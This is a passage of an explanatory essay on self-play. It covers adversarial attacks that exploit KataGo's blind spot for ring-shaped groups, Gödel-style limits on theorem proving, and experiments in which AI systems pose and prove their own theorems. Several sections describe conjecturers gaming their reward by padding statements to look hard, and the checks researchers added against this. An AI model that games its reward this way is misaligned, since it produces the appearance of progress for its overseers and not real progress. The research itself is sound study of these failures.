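Go has every feature that the other games lack, so self-play should be safest there. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned mainly by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is far stronger than people in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested whether another program could learn to beat KataGo.

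The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

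The attack works because KataGo misjudges the danger to stones connected in a ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group, then closes in on the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to save it in time. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

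KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the blind spot in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to repair it. Fights between groups vary enormously, and self-play explores the ordinary ones fairly well. But rings rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so the network trains on few of them, and what it learns about other groups doesn't carry over. A matched opponent shares the learner's blind spots, so it never exploits them.

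*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 started a small share of practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type behind modern language models, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

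The first two repairs worked well against attackers that the defender had already met. Tseng and colleagues then trained new ones.

| Defender | New attack | Defender's search (positions per move) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
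| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move, so these losses can't be explained by a weakened program. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attacks often took little computation. The attacker that won 91% of its games needed 6% as much as its target had used in training.

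The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when that defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But a different attacker still won 42% against a defender that searched far more positions. The transformer also lost, so the old network type can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues regard training against a single, identical opponent as a likely remaining explanation. The rarity of ring attacks in training can't fully explain these failures, since the nine-round defender faced them in 18% of its training games and still lost to new variations.

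These results show that a rising Elo rating doesn't establish that a program is approaching optimal play. A rating summarises results against the opponents a program happens to meet, whereas optimal play, in the sense of the minimax theorem, depends on the result against whichever possible opponent does best against it. KataGo's average performance is superb, but it won only about 3% of its games against the original attacker, so its worst-case result was no better than that. The Hex programs that broke even with a perfect player may also have had weaknesses, since a different opponent could have exposed mistakes that this one never provoked.

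KataGo, the attacker and a human amateur also form a cycle. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. In the spinning-top model, cycles occur among strategies of similar strength, but this one includes both a superhuman program and a program that amateurs can beat. None of the search programs in the spinning-top experiments searched for a particular opponent's weakness, so those experiments may have missed cycles like this one.

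KataGo has continued to improve in ordinary play. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's new transformer network is significantly stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. But Tseng and colleagues' own transformer lost to a ring attack, so the change of network is little reason to think the blind spot has gone.

People can also still beat KataGo without a trick if they get a modest head start. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. In the deciding game, Shin began about 18.5 points ahead, avoided fights and won by 11.5. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Observers had expected KataGo to win because it had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap. The match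 did not test ring attacks, but it implies that KataGo's advantage over the best human, under those time limits, is roughly two stones.

### Which features mattered

| Feature | Game without it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules available to the search | Go, chess and shogi as MuZero learned them | Strength stayed the same, but training still needed real games and results |
| Mostly transitive strength | Xiangqi, StarCraft II | Varied opponents made programs harder to exploit in Xiangqi; AlphaStar used a league and human games |
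| Nothing hidden | Two-player poker | Self-play worked with a different algorithm |
| Only two players | Seven-player Diplomacy | A method that was superhuman with two players was average among human-like ones |
| Opposed payoffs | Hanabi | Scores with copies were high, but fell with unfamiliar partners |
| Opposed payoffs | Negotiation, semi-competitive and cooperative | Scores rose even with people, mostly through more agreements; the zero-sum version failed |
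| None | Go as KataGo plays it | Superhuman strength, with weaknesses that a weak specialist could exploit |

Knowing the rules in advance and seeing the whole board were helpful but not necessary. Transitive strength mattered more, but training against a wider range of opponents can partly make up for its absence. The combination of two players and opposed payoffs is harder to replace, because it makes an equilibrium strategy safe against unfamiliar opponents. In games without that combination, programs did best with players they hadn't trained with when they had human data or a training method that discouraged conventions only their training partners would understand.

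Every success depended on results determined by the game rather than by the program's own judgment, and on enough successful games to learn from. The zero-sum negotiators had such results but too few successful games. All of these games provide a result. The nearest mathematical equivalent to a game without one would be self-play without a proof checker.

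## Whether mathematics is an unlimited game: the theory

Formal mathematics has exact rules, and a proof checker gives an exact verdict on every finished proof. That verdict is more reliable than the result of a game, because it doesn't depend on who examines the proof, whereas KataGo's wins depended on which opponents it happened to meet. But formal mathematics lacks most of the other features that make self-play work in Go.

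| Feature | Go | Proving theorems in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that a computer can apply | Yes | Yes |
| A result for every attempt | Every game has one | Only a successful attempt has one |
| An opponent of equal strength | A copy of the program | None, so someone has to supply statements of suitable difficulty |
| Opposed payoffs | Yes | No second player |
| Mostly transitive strength | Yes, in ordinary play | Provers never meet, and two provers may each prove theorems that the other can't |
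| A finite game | Yes, so optimal play exists | No |
| A built-in goal | Winning | None, since the checker accepts trivial and deep theorems alike |

A program that loses a game of Go learns that some of its moves were bad, but a prover that fails 10,000 times to prove a statement learns almost nothing. The statement may be false, its proof may be slightly too hard, or its shortest proof may run to a million pages, and the failures look the same in each case. Trying to prove the negation as well helps, because a proof of either one settles the question, but for some statements neither proof exists.

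### Why the tasks never run out

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no workable set of axioms settles every question about whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the conditions, which include a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser. The system must be consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), contain a modest amount of arithmetic, and have axioms that a program can recognise. Every such system has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as an axiom creates a larger system that meets the same conditions, so it too has a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove.

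Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved a related result in 1936, that no program can determine for every statement whether a system proves it. It is easy to write a program that lists every theorem of a system. The program goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and prints the statement that it proves. Every provable statement eventually appears, but one that hasn't appeared after a year may appear tomorrow or never. If every statement or its negation had a proof, one of the two would always appear eventually, and the listing program would settle every case. Since no program can do that, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

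It also implies that theorems get harder without limit. Suppose a formula could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement was provable by checking every string up to that limit. No program can do this, so however fast a formula grows, some theorem needs a proof longer than the formula's limit.

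Mathematics is therefore endless in a stronger sense than multiplication, where the standard method gives every answer. No such method exists for arithmetic as a whole, but some parts of mathematics have one. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that settles every statement of Euclidean geometry that can be written in a basic logical language, and Mojżesz Presburger found one for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A system that trained only on these subjects would have a ceiling in principle, as a chess program does, even if the procedures are too slow to use.

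### Endless theorems without progress

The listing program shows that endless tasks don't imply sustained improvement. It never runs out of theorems and eventually proves everything provable, but the way it searches never changes.

Most of its output would also be worthless. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) picture all provable statements as a network that grows from the axioms, with a link wherever a rule of logic leads from some statements to a new one. They show how fast it grows with a deliberately silly example. Joining every pair of k statements with "and", then repeating this with the results, increases the number of statements from k to roughly k², k⁴, k⁸ and so on. Ten statements become about 10³² after five rounds, and none of the new ones adds anything to the original ten.

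Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics people care about is distinguished by being compressible. Writing 999 in strokes takes 999 of them, but with extra symbols for ten and a hundred it takes only 27 symbols. A few well-chosen abbreviations thus greatly shorten every large number. They shorten arbitrary strings of letters much less, because order matters in a string and a small set of abbreviations covers few of the possible strings.

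Aksenov and colleagues looked for this pattern in Mathlib, a Lean library with hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems. They measured the length of each item as written, and again after replacing every defined term with its definition until only basic symbols remained. The written length stayed about the same however many layers of definitions lay beneath an item. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest item expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This pattern resembles that of the numbers rather than that of the arbitrary strings. They infer that human mathematics grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of size, within a space of valid deductions that grows exponentially.

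That is a lot to infer from one library. Mathlib's contributors choose what goes into it and prefer economical definitions, so the measurements describe what people choose to write down. The models of numbers and strings are also far simpler than real proofs. But the measurements make the idea that interesting theorems are rare somewhat more concrete, and Aksenov and colleagues suggest using compression to guide automated provers. A short statement with a very long proof would score highly, especially if other valuable theorems depended on it.

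### Adding new axioms in stages

A prover that works from fixed axioms can prove only their consequences. This limit matters little in practice, because the standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, and a prover would run out of computing power long before it ran out of consequences. But to grow without limit, a system would need a source of new axioms.

Gödel's second theorem suggests a source. A system that meets roughly the conditions above can't prove its own consistency. Anyone who trusts its axioms presumably believes that they are consistent, and can add this belief as a new axiom:

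T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

and so on. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains how Turing took this further. Once all the finite stages are in place, one can pool their axioms into a single system, called stage ω, then add that stage ω is consistent to obtain stage ω+1.

Turing proved that if every whole number has some property, and a computer can check the property for each number, then some version of stage ω+1 proves that every whole number has it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a claim of this kind, so if it is true, some version of stage ω+1 proves it.

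The trick lies in choosing the program that lists the axioms. Expressing "these axioms are consistent" in arithmetic requires such a program, and different programs can list the same axioms. In a simplified version, the program prints the usual axioms and, in between, tests the even numbers greater than 2 one at a time. If it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, it prints 0 = 1 as another axiom. The axioms on its list can be consistent only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so assuming their consistency makes the conjecture easy to prove. If the conjecture is true, the program prints only the usual axioms, but nobody can be sure of that without already knowing that the conjecture is true. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem was "of no value" as a way of finding proofs.

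In 1962 Solomon Feferman obtained a stronger result by adding a stronger axiom at each stage, roughly that whatever the current axioms prove is true. With suitable descriptions of the stages, every true statement of arithmetic can be proved at some stage. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give simpler proofs and work out how many stages are necessary. For true statements that infinitely many numbers have some checkable property, the form of the twin prime conjecture, stage ω+1 is always enough, and some of them can't be proved any earlier. Pakhomov and colleagues regard such bounds as bad news. If every true statement of a given form can be proved by the same stage, the number of stages can't measure how deep a theorem is, and the difficulty lies instead in finding the right description of the stages.

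Feferman showed that some routes through the stages of adding axioms reach every arithmetical truth, but, as Walsh explains, identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves. A program that adds axioms by its own rule can't prove every arithmetical truth either. Another program could run it and list everything it will ever prove, so the whole process amounts to a single formal system, which is incomplete like any other. The same is true of a program that learns, provided it receives no outside input.

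People adopt new axioms and argue about them. Walsh notes that the axiom systems that arise in practice can be ordered by strength, though artificial ones needn't be, and that nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to prove why. A proof checker can't judge new axioms, because it accepts whatever axioms it is given. A false axiom can make many theorems easier to prove, and a contradictory one makes every statement easy to prove. Training that rewarded accepted proofs would therefore favour bad axioms, unless somebody judged the axioms separately.

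### Novel and learnable

The trivial theorems suggest that "endless" is the wrong property to ask for. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a more demanding one. A system produces a series of things, which could be theorems, designs or strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both

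- novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so something harder to predict is always on its way; and
- learnable: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T), so seeing more of the series always helps.

A television that shows random noise fails because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next one. Joining old theorems with "and" fails for anyone who has noticed the rule.

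Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo as open-ended, treating successive versions of the program as the series. Expert players found its moves surprising, improved by studying them, and then met later versions that surprised them again. Hughes and colleagues also call AlphaGo narrow, because practice at Go can't by itself produce discoveries in science.

The verdict depends heavily on the observer. Someone who knew optimal play and predicted only how often each version would beat them would never find any version novel, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from the newer versions. In mathematics, no program can be the observer who already knows everything, because no program can settle every statement. But someone with a copy of the theorem-producing program and a faster computer could still predict its every output, so novelty in mathematics also depends on the observer.

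Strictly, a program that reaches a plateau isn't open-ended, because an open-ended program must keep producing novelty forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a program to count as open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its behaviour stopped yielding much novelty after about a month because the variety of tasks and the size of its network were limited. AlphaGo must have a time limit too, because Go is finite. An endless supply of theorems would remove the limit on the variety of tasks, but not the limit set by the size of the network.

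Barkeshli and colleagues include a similar requirement among ten criteria for an AI that discovers mathematics by itself. When it runs in a closed loop, adding its results to what it knows, it should keep making new discoveries in each round indefinitely. They also require it to pick out a few results as especially interesting, and they want independent checks of those choices, including human evaluation.

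### Why mathematicians keep producing results worth having

Mathematicians have made such choices for centuries with very little guidance from the outside world. In *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks how they do it and compares mathematics with speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. Speedrunners also never run out of problems, because once they have mastered a game they can add a condition, such as finishing Super Mario 64 without jumping. They put in extraordinary effort and use serious mathematics, but Branwen knows of no speedrunning breakthrough that has been useful to another technical field.

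Branwen argues that progress in speedrunning depends on "brute facts", such as a programming error at one spot in one game. Such a fact has no shorter explanation and never comes up again. Mathematicians study patterns simple enough to recur in unexpected places, as when an old question about factoring large numbers became important for secret codes. A good theorem, like a function in a programmer's standard library, is hard to write but shortens a great deal of later work.

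Simplicity alone can't explain what makes mathematics interesting, because countless simple sums interest no one. Branwen adds a process of selection, in which mathematicians gain students, funding and prestige when other people use their results. Fields gradually lose support if nobody outside them uses their results, and the habits of successful mathematicians survive as what mathematicians call taste. Very occasionally, governments and other funders are reminded by a practical application of why they fund mathematics.

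The account is plausible but would be hard to test, because few people remain to defend the fields that died out. It does identify taste as something that neither the rules of logic nor a proof checker supplies. AlphaZero had no equivalent of taste and did not need one. Branwen points out that it plays Go superbly but cannot invent a variant of Go worth playing. A conjecturer has to do something like that in every round, so designers worry that it will drift into useless statements.

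Branwen is optimistic that machines can acquire taste. He argues that taste must consist of fairly simple principles, because mathematicians pick it up quickly and centuries of sparse feedback couldn't have shaped anything elaborate. Language models may already have most of it from their training and need only slight adjustment to use it, a conjecture that experiments can test.

### Chen and Li's theorem

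Gödel's theorem concerns what there is to prove and does not cover systems that learn to prove it. Chen and Li present what they believe is the first theoretical analysis of such a system. Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds of self-play. This sounds like a mathematical version of the argument for unlimited growth.

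They treat theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems are neighbours only if every prover of the type under study has nearly the same solve rate on both, so being neighbours is a matter of difficulty and need not involve similar wording. The result rests on five assumptions, in which p is a fixed solve rate such as one half:

1. The system starts with a collection of theorems whose proofs it knows.
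2. Given enough examples from any collection of theorems with known proofs, training produces a prover with a solve rate of at least p on all but a small share ε of that collection.
3. The solve rates of any one prover on two neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. There are infinitely many theorems, each has finitely many neighbours, and the graph is well connected.

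Each round begins by training a prover on the current collection. The conjecturer then takes theorems from the collection and moves from each to a randomly chosen neighbour. By assumption 2, the prover has a solve rate of at least p on nearly all the old theorems, so by assumption 3 it has a solve rate of at least p/2 on nearly all the new ones. A few attempts are enough to find a proof, and the newly proved theorems form the collection for the next round.

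In the simplest version, where the conjecturer is equally likely to choose any neighbour, "well connected" means that some fixed number κ satisfies

κ·|∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every finite set A of theorems. Here deg(A) is the number of neighbours of each theorem in A, added up, and |∂A| is the number of links that lead from A to theorems outside it. However much the prover has learned, at least a share 1/κ of the links from what it knows must lead somewhere new. If ε is below 1/(2κ²), then after t rounds the prover can, with high probability, prove at least

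C × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

theorems, where C depends on the starting collection.

Two graphs illustrate the condition. The first is an endlessly branching tree, in which every theorem has three neighbours and the links never form a loop. In any connected set of n theorems, the neighbour counts add up to 3n. The n − 1 links within the set are each counted twice in that total, so 3n − 2(n − 1) = n + 2 links lead outside. The ratio 3n/(n + 2) is always below 3, so κ = 3 works. A disconnected set of n theorems has even more links leading outside, so κ = 3 works for it too.

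In the second graph, the theorems lie on a line, each with one neighbour on either side. The neighbour counts of n consecutive theorems add up to 2n, but only two links lead outside the group, one at each end. The condition would therefore require κ to be at least n for every n, which no fixed κ can satisfy.

| | Branching tree | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of n connected theorems, added up | 3n | 2n |
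| Links leading outside | n + 2 | 2 |
| Value of κ needed | 3 is always enough | At least n, so no fixed value works |
| Theorems within 20 steps of the start | 3,145,726 | 41 |

Learning on the line needn't stop, but it slows down. A conjecturer that moves at random typically takes 100 rounds to get about 10 steps from its starting point, and 400 rounds to get about 20 steps away.

Even on the tree, the guarantee is much weaker than one would expect from the number of theorems within reach. With κ = 3 and perfect training, the formula guarantees at least 12% growth per round. If training fails on 5% of the collection, the guaranteed growth falls to 1.2%, and if it fails on 5.6%, the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

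### The assumptions and real mathematics

The theorem depends mainly on Assumption 2. The assumption applies to any collection, however hard and however far from the starting point, and the number of training examples it requires doesn't increase from round to round. The type of prover is also fixed, so a network of the same size has to handle a body of theorems that grows exponentially forever. It can do this only if it finds general methods that keep working. Sustained improvement depends on whether a real network finds such methods or reaches a plateau, as AdA did, and the theorem assumes that it finds them.

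Assumptions 3 and 4 are hard to satisfy together, though each is easy to satisfy alone. Small changes in wording can turn an easy problem into a very hard one. Whole numbers that satisfy x² + y² = z² are easy to find, but proving that no positive ones satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any n above 2 took more than three centuries. Chen and Li avoid this problem by defining neighbours as statements of similar difficulty, but the conjecturer must then be able to find them. Their points are also all theorems, whereas a real conjecturer proposes false statements as well, and no program can filter out every statement that lacks a proof.

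Chen and Li give an example from cryptography in which neighbours are easy to find. The problem is to find which power of a fixed base leaves a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. When the divisor is 23, for instance, 2⁷ leaves 13 and 2⁸ leaves 3. Someone who can find the exponent for 13 can also find it for 3, by undoing one multiplication by 2 to get from 3 to 13, then adding one to the exponent for 13. The two problems are therefore plausibly of similar difficulty. But the neighbours form a ring, which is a straight line with its ends joined, so the example illustrates assumptions 3 and 4 without satisfying assumption 5.

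A graph of worthless theorems can easily satisfy assumption 5. If we give any theorem X two new neighbours, "X and 0 = 0" and "0 = 0 and X", and repeat this for each new theorem, we get a branching tree with κ = 3. Listing neighbours is trivial, and neighbouring statements should be about equally easy for a prover that has learned to strip off "0 = 0". Within 20 steps, the tree contains more than two million theorems, all equivalent to X.

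It is much less clear whether the mathematics people value is as well connected. Under Assumption 5, the number of theorems within reach must grow exponentially with distance. If Aksenov and colleagues are right that human mathematics grows only polynomially, a graph limited to human mathematics might well violate the assumption. The comparison is loose, because they measure the length of expressions, while Chen and Li's distances depend on difficulty. But it suggests that exponential growth is easiest to obtain among the least valuable theorems.

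Exponential growth per round, as in the theorem, also needn't mean acceleration in real time, because later rounds may involve longer statements and slower proofs. Some starting examples are lost along the way, so with ε at 5%, the system may need about 170 times as many of them to reach round 100 as it would with perfect training.

Chen and Li point out two further simplifications. Unlike the conjecturer in STP, theirs doesn't adjust to what is difficult for the current prover. It also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z". Mathematicians constantly combine results this way, and a network like the one Barkeshli and colleagues describe, where several statements can jointly lead to a new one, might represent this better.

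### More theorems without more variety

Chen and Li recognise that a prover could keep adding theorems to its total by learning ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove, on the idea that it could reduce these to problems it knows. In their illustration, two provers can each prove six theorems, but one has many more within reach because its six are spread over two clusters instead of one.

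On a well-connected graph, the two measures rise together because every finite set of theorems has many links leading out of it. They diverge when the graph consists of dense clusters with few links between them, which is a reasonable model of separate fields of mathematics. A conjecturer that moves at random on such a graph will spend most of its time in the cluster where it started.

As a remedy, Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different places. They prove that it helps on an idealised graph of equal clusters. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems, and every theorem has a link to each of four other clusters. A random move leaves the cluster about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 80% for the improved conjecturer.

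This would stop a prover from spending forever on one kind of problem, but it doesn't ensure that the other kinds are any better. In the tree of "0 = 0" statements, every finite set has many links leading out, so a prover's knowledge there would score as highly diverse on Chen and Li's measure. The measure depends entirely on which theorems count as neighbours, and neighbours only have to be similar in difficulty, so the graph doesn't record whether a theorem is useful for proving anything else.

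## Experiments with systems that pose and prove their own theorems

Chen and Li's growth theorem assumes that a conjecturer can always find statements just beyond what the prover can already prove, and that the prover can always learn from them. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that test both assumptions. The provers improve, but the recurring problem is that the conjecturers tend to drift towards difficult statements that are not worth proving.

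### Minimo: starting from axioms alone

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues built Minimo, the closest mathematical counterpart to AlphaZero. Minimo started with the axioms of a small area of mathematics and a randomly initialized language model, and had no human theorems, proofs or text to learn from.

A randomly initialized language model writes gibberish, so after each symbol, Minimo uses a program to work out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses only among those. Every completed statement is well-formed, although many of the early ones are false. Minimo then looks for a proof with a tree search much like AlphaZero's, in which the same language model suggests steps and estimates how promising each position is.

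Minimo measures a statement's difficulty by how unlikely the current prover was to find the proof by following its first guesses. If a proof has four steps and the prover gives each a probability of 50%, the whole proof has a probability of 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 10,000 at 10% a step. In each batch of proved statements, Minimo labels the tenth with the least likely proofs "hard" and the half with the most likely proofs "trivial". The conjecturer trains on the labelled statements and then tries to generate hard ones. Because the labels depend on the current prover, a statement that is hard in one round may be trivial two rounds later.

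At first, the search found proofs for only 10–20% of the statements. Poesia and colleagues partly made up for the lack of feedback from failed searches by training Minimo on what those searches proved along the way. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then trains as if that had been the goal. One round of searches could yield hundreds of such statements. When Poesia and colleagues removed this method, the conjecturer soon produced only easy statements and never recovered.

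They ran Minimo on three subjects for five rounds of 200 statements each. Proofs became longer in all three.

| Subject | Average steps per proof, early → late | Longest proof, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5 | 4 → 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving human-written theorems it had never trained on, 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

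But the gains were shrinking by the last rounds, and the statements were mostly getting harder by getting longer. In group theory, where e stands for the element that changes nothing when multiplied, Minimo's early statements included e = e. The last round's longest proof, at nine steps, was of this:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Without the multiplications by e, the conclusion is that e = (g⁻¹)², which the statement already assumed. Poesia and colleagues attribute such padding to Minimo's inability to use earlier theorems as lemmas. Minimo proves every theorem from the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. Deep theorems were out of its reach, so padding was the easiest way to make a statement harder.

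### Systems that reuse their theorems

Ota, Osa and Harada's *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) added a library of proved theorems to a system of this kind. The system too started with only three axioms and one rule of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Each proof attempt was limited to seven steps. After each generation of training, the system added some of its theorems to the library, where later proofs could use them as steps. Priority went to general theorems that the prover had proved but couldn't reliably prove again. A library theorem counts as one step however long its own proof was, so with each generation the system could use seven steps to prove theorems whose full proofs were longer.

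After six generations, the system had discovered tens of thousands of theorems and had a library of 38. Its discoveries included 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems. Ota and colleagues gave the library to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model that had solved about 23% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5 solved more problems with the library than without it. This is better evidence of the library's value than a count of theorems, because the theorems helped a prover that had no part in choosing them.

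Propositional logic is a very limited subject, though. A truth table can settle any statement in it, so it has a ceiling in principle, as Euclidean geometry does. Each generation also added a preset number of theorems, falling from 20 in the first to none in the sixth, so the experiment doesn't show how long a library can keep growing usefully.

Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, built a library of theorems without training a model. In their Conjecturing-Proving Loop, OpenAI's o3 model proposes statements and tries to prove them in Lean, reading all previously accepted theorems and proofs before each new round. The researchers supplied definitions of three little-known kinds of set in topology, under neutral names so that the model couldn't just recall facts about them. They wanted to see whether it would rediscover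 a published theorem, that the intersection of two α-open sets is also α-open.

It did so in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop, in which the model wrote each statement and its proof together, never did in 20 runs, even though it produced about three times as many theorems. The reason is easy to calculate. Suppose the model proposes a theorem with probability s and each attempt to prove it succeeds with probability r. The simpler loop finds the theorem in proportion to s × r. A loop that makes up to N attempts at each statement finds it in proportion to

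s × (1 − (1 − r)^N)

If the model proposes two theorems equally often, one with r = 50% and one with r = 1%, the simpler loop finds the easier one 50 times as often as the harder one. With the 16 attempts that Kasaura and colleagues allowed, the ratio falls to about 7.

Reading earlier proofs helped as well. The model re-proved 99% of its 2,123 theorems when it could read the library as it stood before each theorem was discovered, and 91% when it saw only the definitions. It proved the α-open theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with a library and in none of 80 without one. The proof that Kasaura and colleagues print uses no theorem from the library, so the model seems to have picked up methods from the earlier proofs. However, the libraries in the α-open test came from the five runs that had already succeeded, which favoured the attempts with a library. o3 itself did not change, so any gains came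 from the text it read, and the loop's progress depends on how much a fixed model can do with better text.

### STP: training on a large scale

Unlike Minimo, Dong and Ma's STP started from a model already trained on human mathematics. Its targets came mainly from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements that other researchers had machine-translated from informal problems. Rewarding the conjecturer for every hard but solvable statement would also reward padding, so Dong and Ma added three safeguards.

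The first check keeps statements relevant. The conjecturer receives a known theorem and its proof, usually with a lemma from that proof, and its new statement counts only if the prover's proof of it uses the same lemma. The second check filters for elegance by dividing the length of a statement's shortest known proof by the length of the statement. It discards the fifth of statements with the lowest ratios, because a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. This is a rough version of the compression idea in *Compression is all you need*, that short statements with long proofs are valuable.

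The third safeguard is meant to keep the conjectures varied. In early trials, the conjecturer drifted into algebraic manipulation even when it started from number theory, partly because LeanWorkbook contains many inequalities. Dong and Ma therefore matched each unproved target to the conjecture most similar to it and gave more weight in training to conjectures with more matches.

The conjecturer's proposals varied in quality. When given the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it proposed that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder to prove and needs similar techniques. When given the fact that n − 1 always divides nᵏ − 1, it proposed that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. That is true, but the remainder is always 0.

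Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, and it proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, which another group reached with expert iteration, the standard method in which a prover works through a fixed list and trains on its successes. The two systems started from different models, so those figures don't isolate the effect of the conjecturer. Dong and Ma isolated it better by running expert iteration with 64 attempts per target in each round, while STP made 32 attempts at each target and 32 at each conjecture. With the same number of attempts, STP improved much faster.

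The STP paper repeats the comparison in Isabelle, another formal language. Starting from each of two saved versions of the prover, STP improved faster than expert iteration. When only one attempt in 19,000 at the remaining targets worked, expert iteration had almost nothing to train on. STP could also train on proofs of its own conjectures, and the prover proved at least 47% of those.

Training on proofs of conjectures also modestly improved results on problems outside the target list. Dong and Ma retrained the final model with and without its proofs of conjectures. It solved 61.2% of miniF2F, a standard test of mostly school-competition problems, with the proofs and 58.3% without them. On ProofNet, a test of undergraduate problems, the figures were 19.5% and 17.4%.

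The 28.5% is hard to interpret because some of the targets can't be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved targets by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimated from this that a perfect prover would score between 38.7% and 68.5%. By that estimate, STP proved between two fifths and three quarters of the provable targets.

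### Self-Guided Self-Play: three roles and a longer run

Dong and Ma later joined a Stanford group that studied long self-play runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model self-play plateaus because the conjecturer learns to satisfy its reward with needlessly complicated statements. Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a guide that judges the conjectures.

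To get a list of hard problems, they first took a large collection of machine-translated problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and removed those that existing provers solved easily and those whose negation a prover could prove. They then drew 5,000 at random and removed any that GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged impossible, which left 3,323 targets.

All three roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the conjecturer reads each target the prover hasn't solved and writes one simpler statement that should help with it. The prover makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement, and Lean checks every attempt. The prover then trains on its correct proofs, except those for problems it solves more than half the time.

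The conjecturer's reward for a statement is

(1 − s) × G

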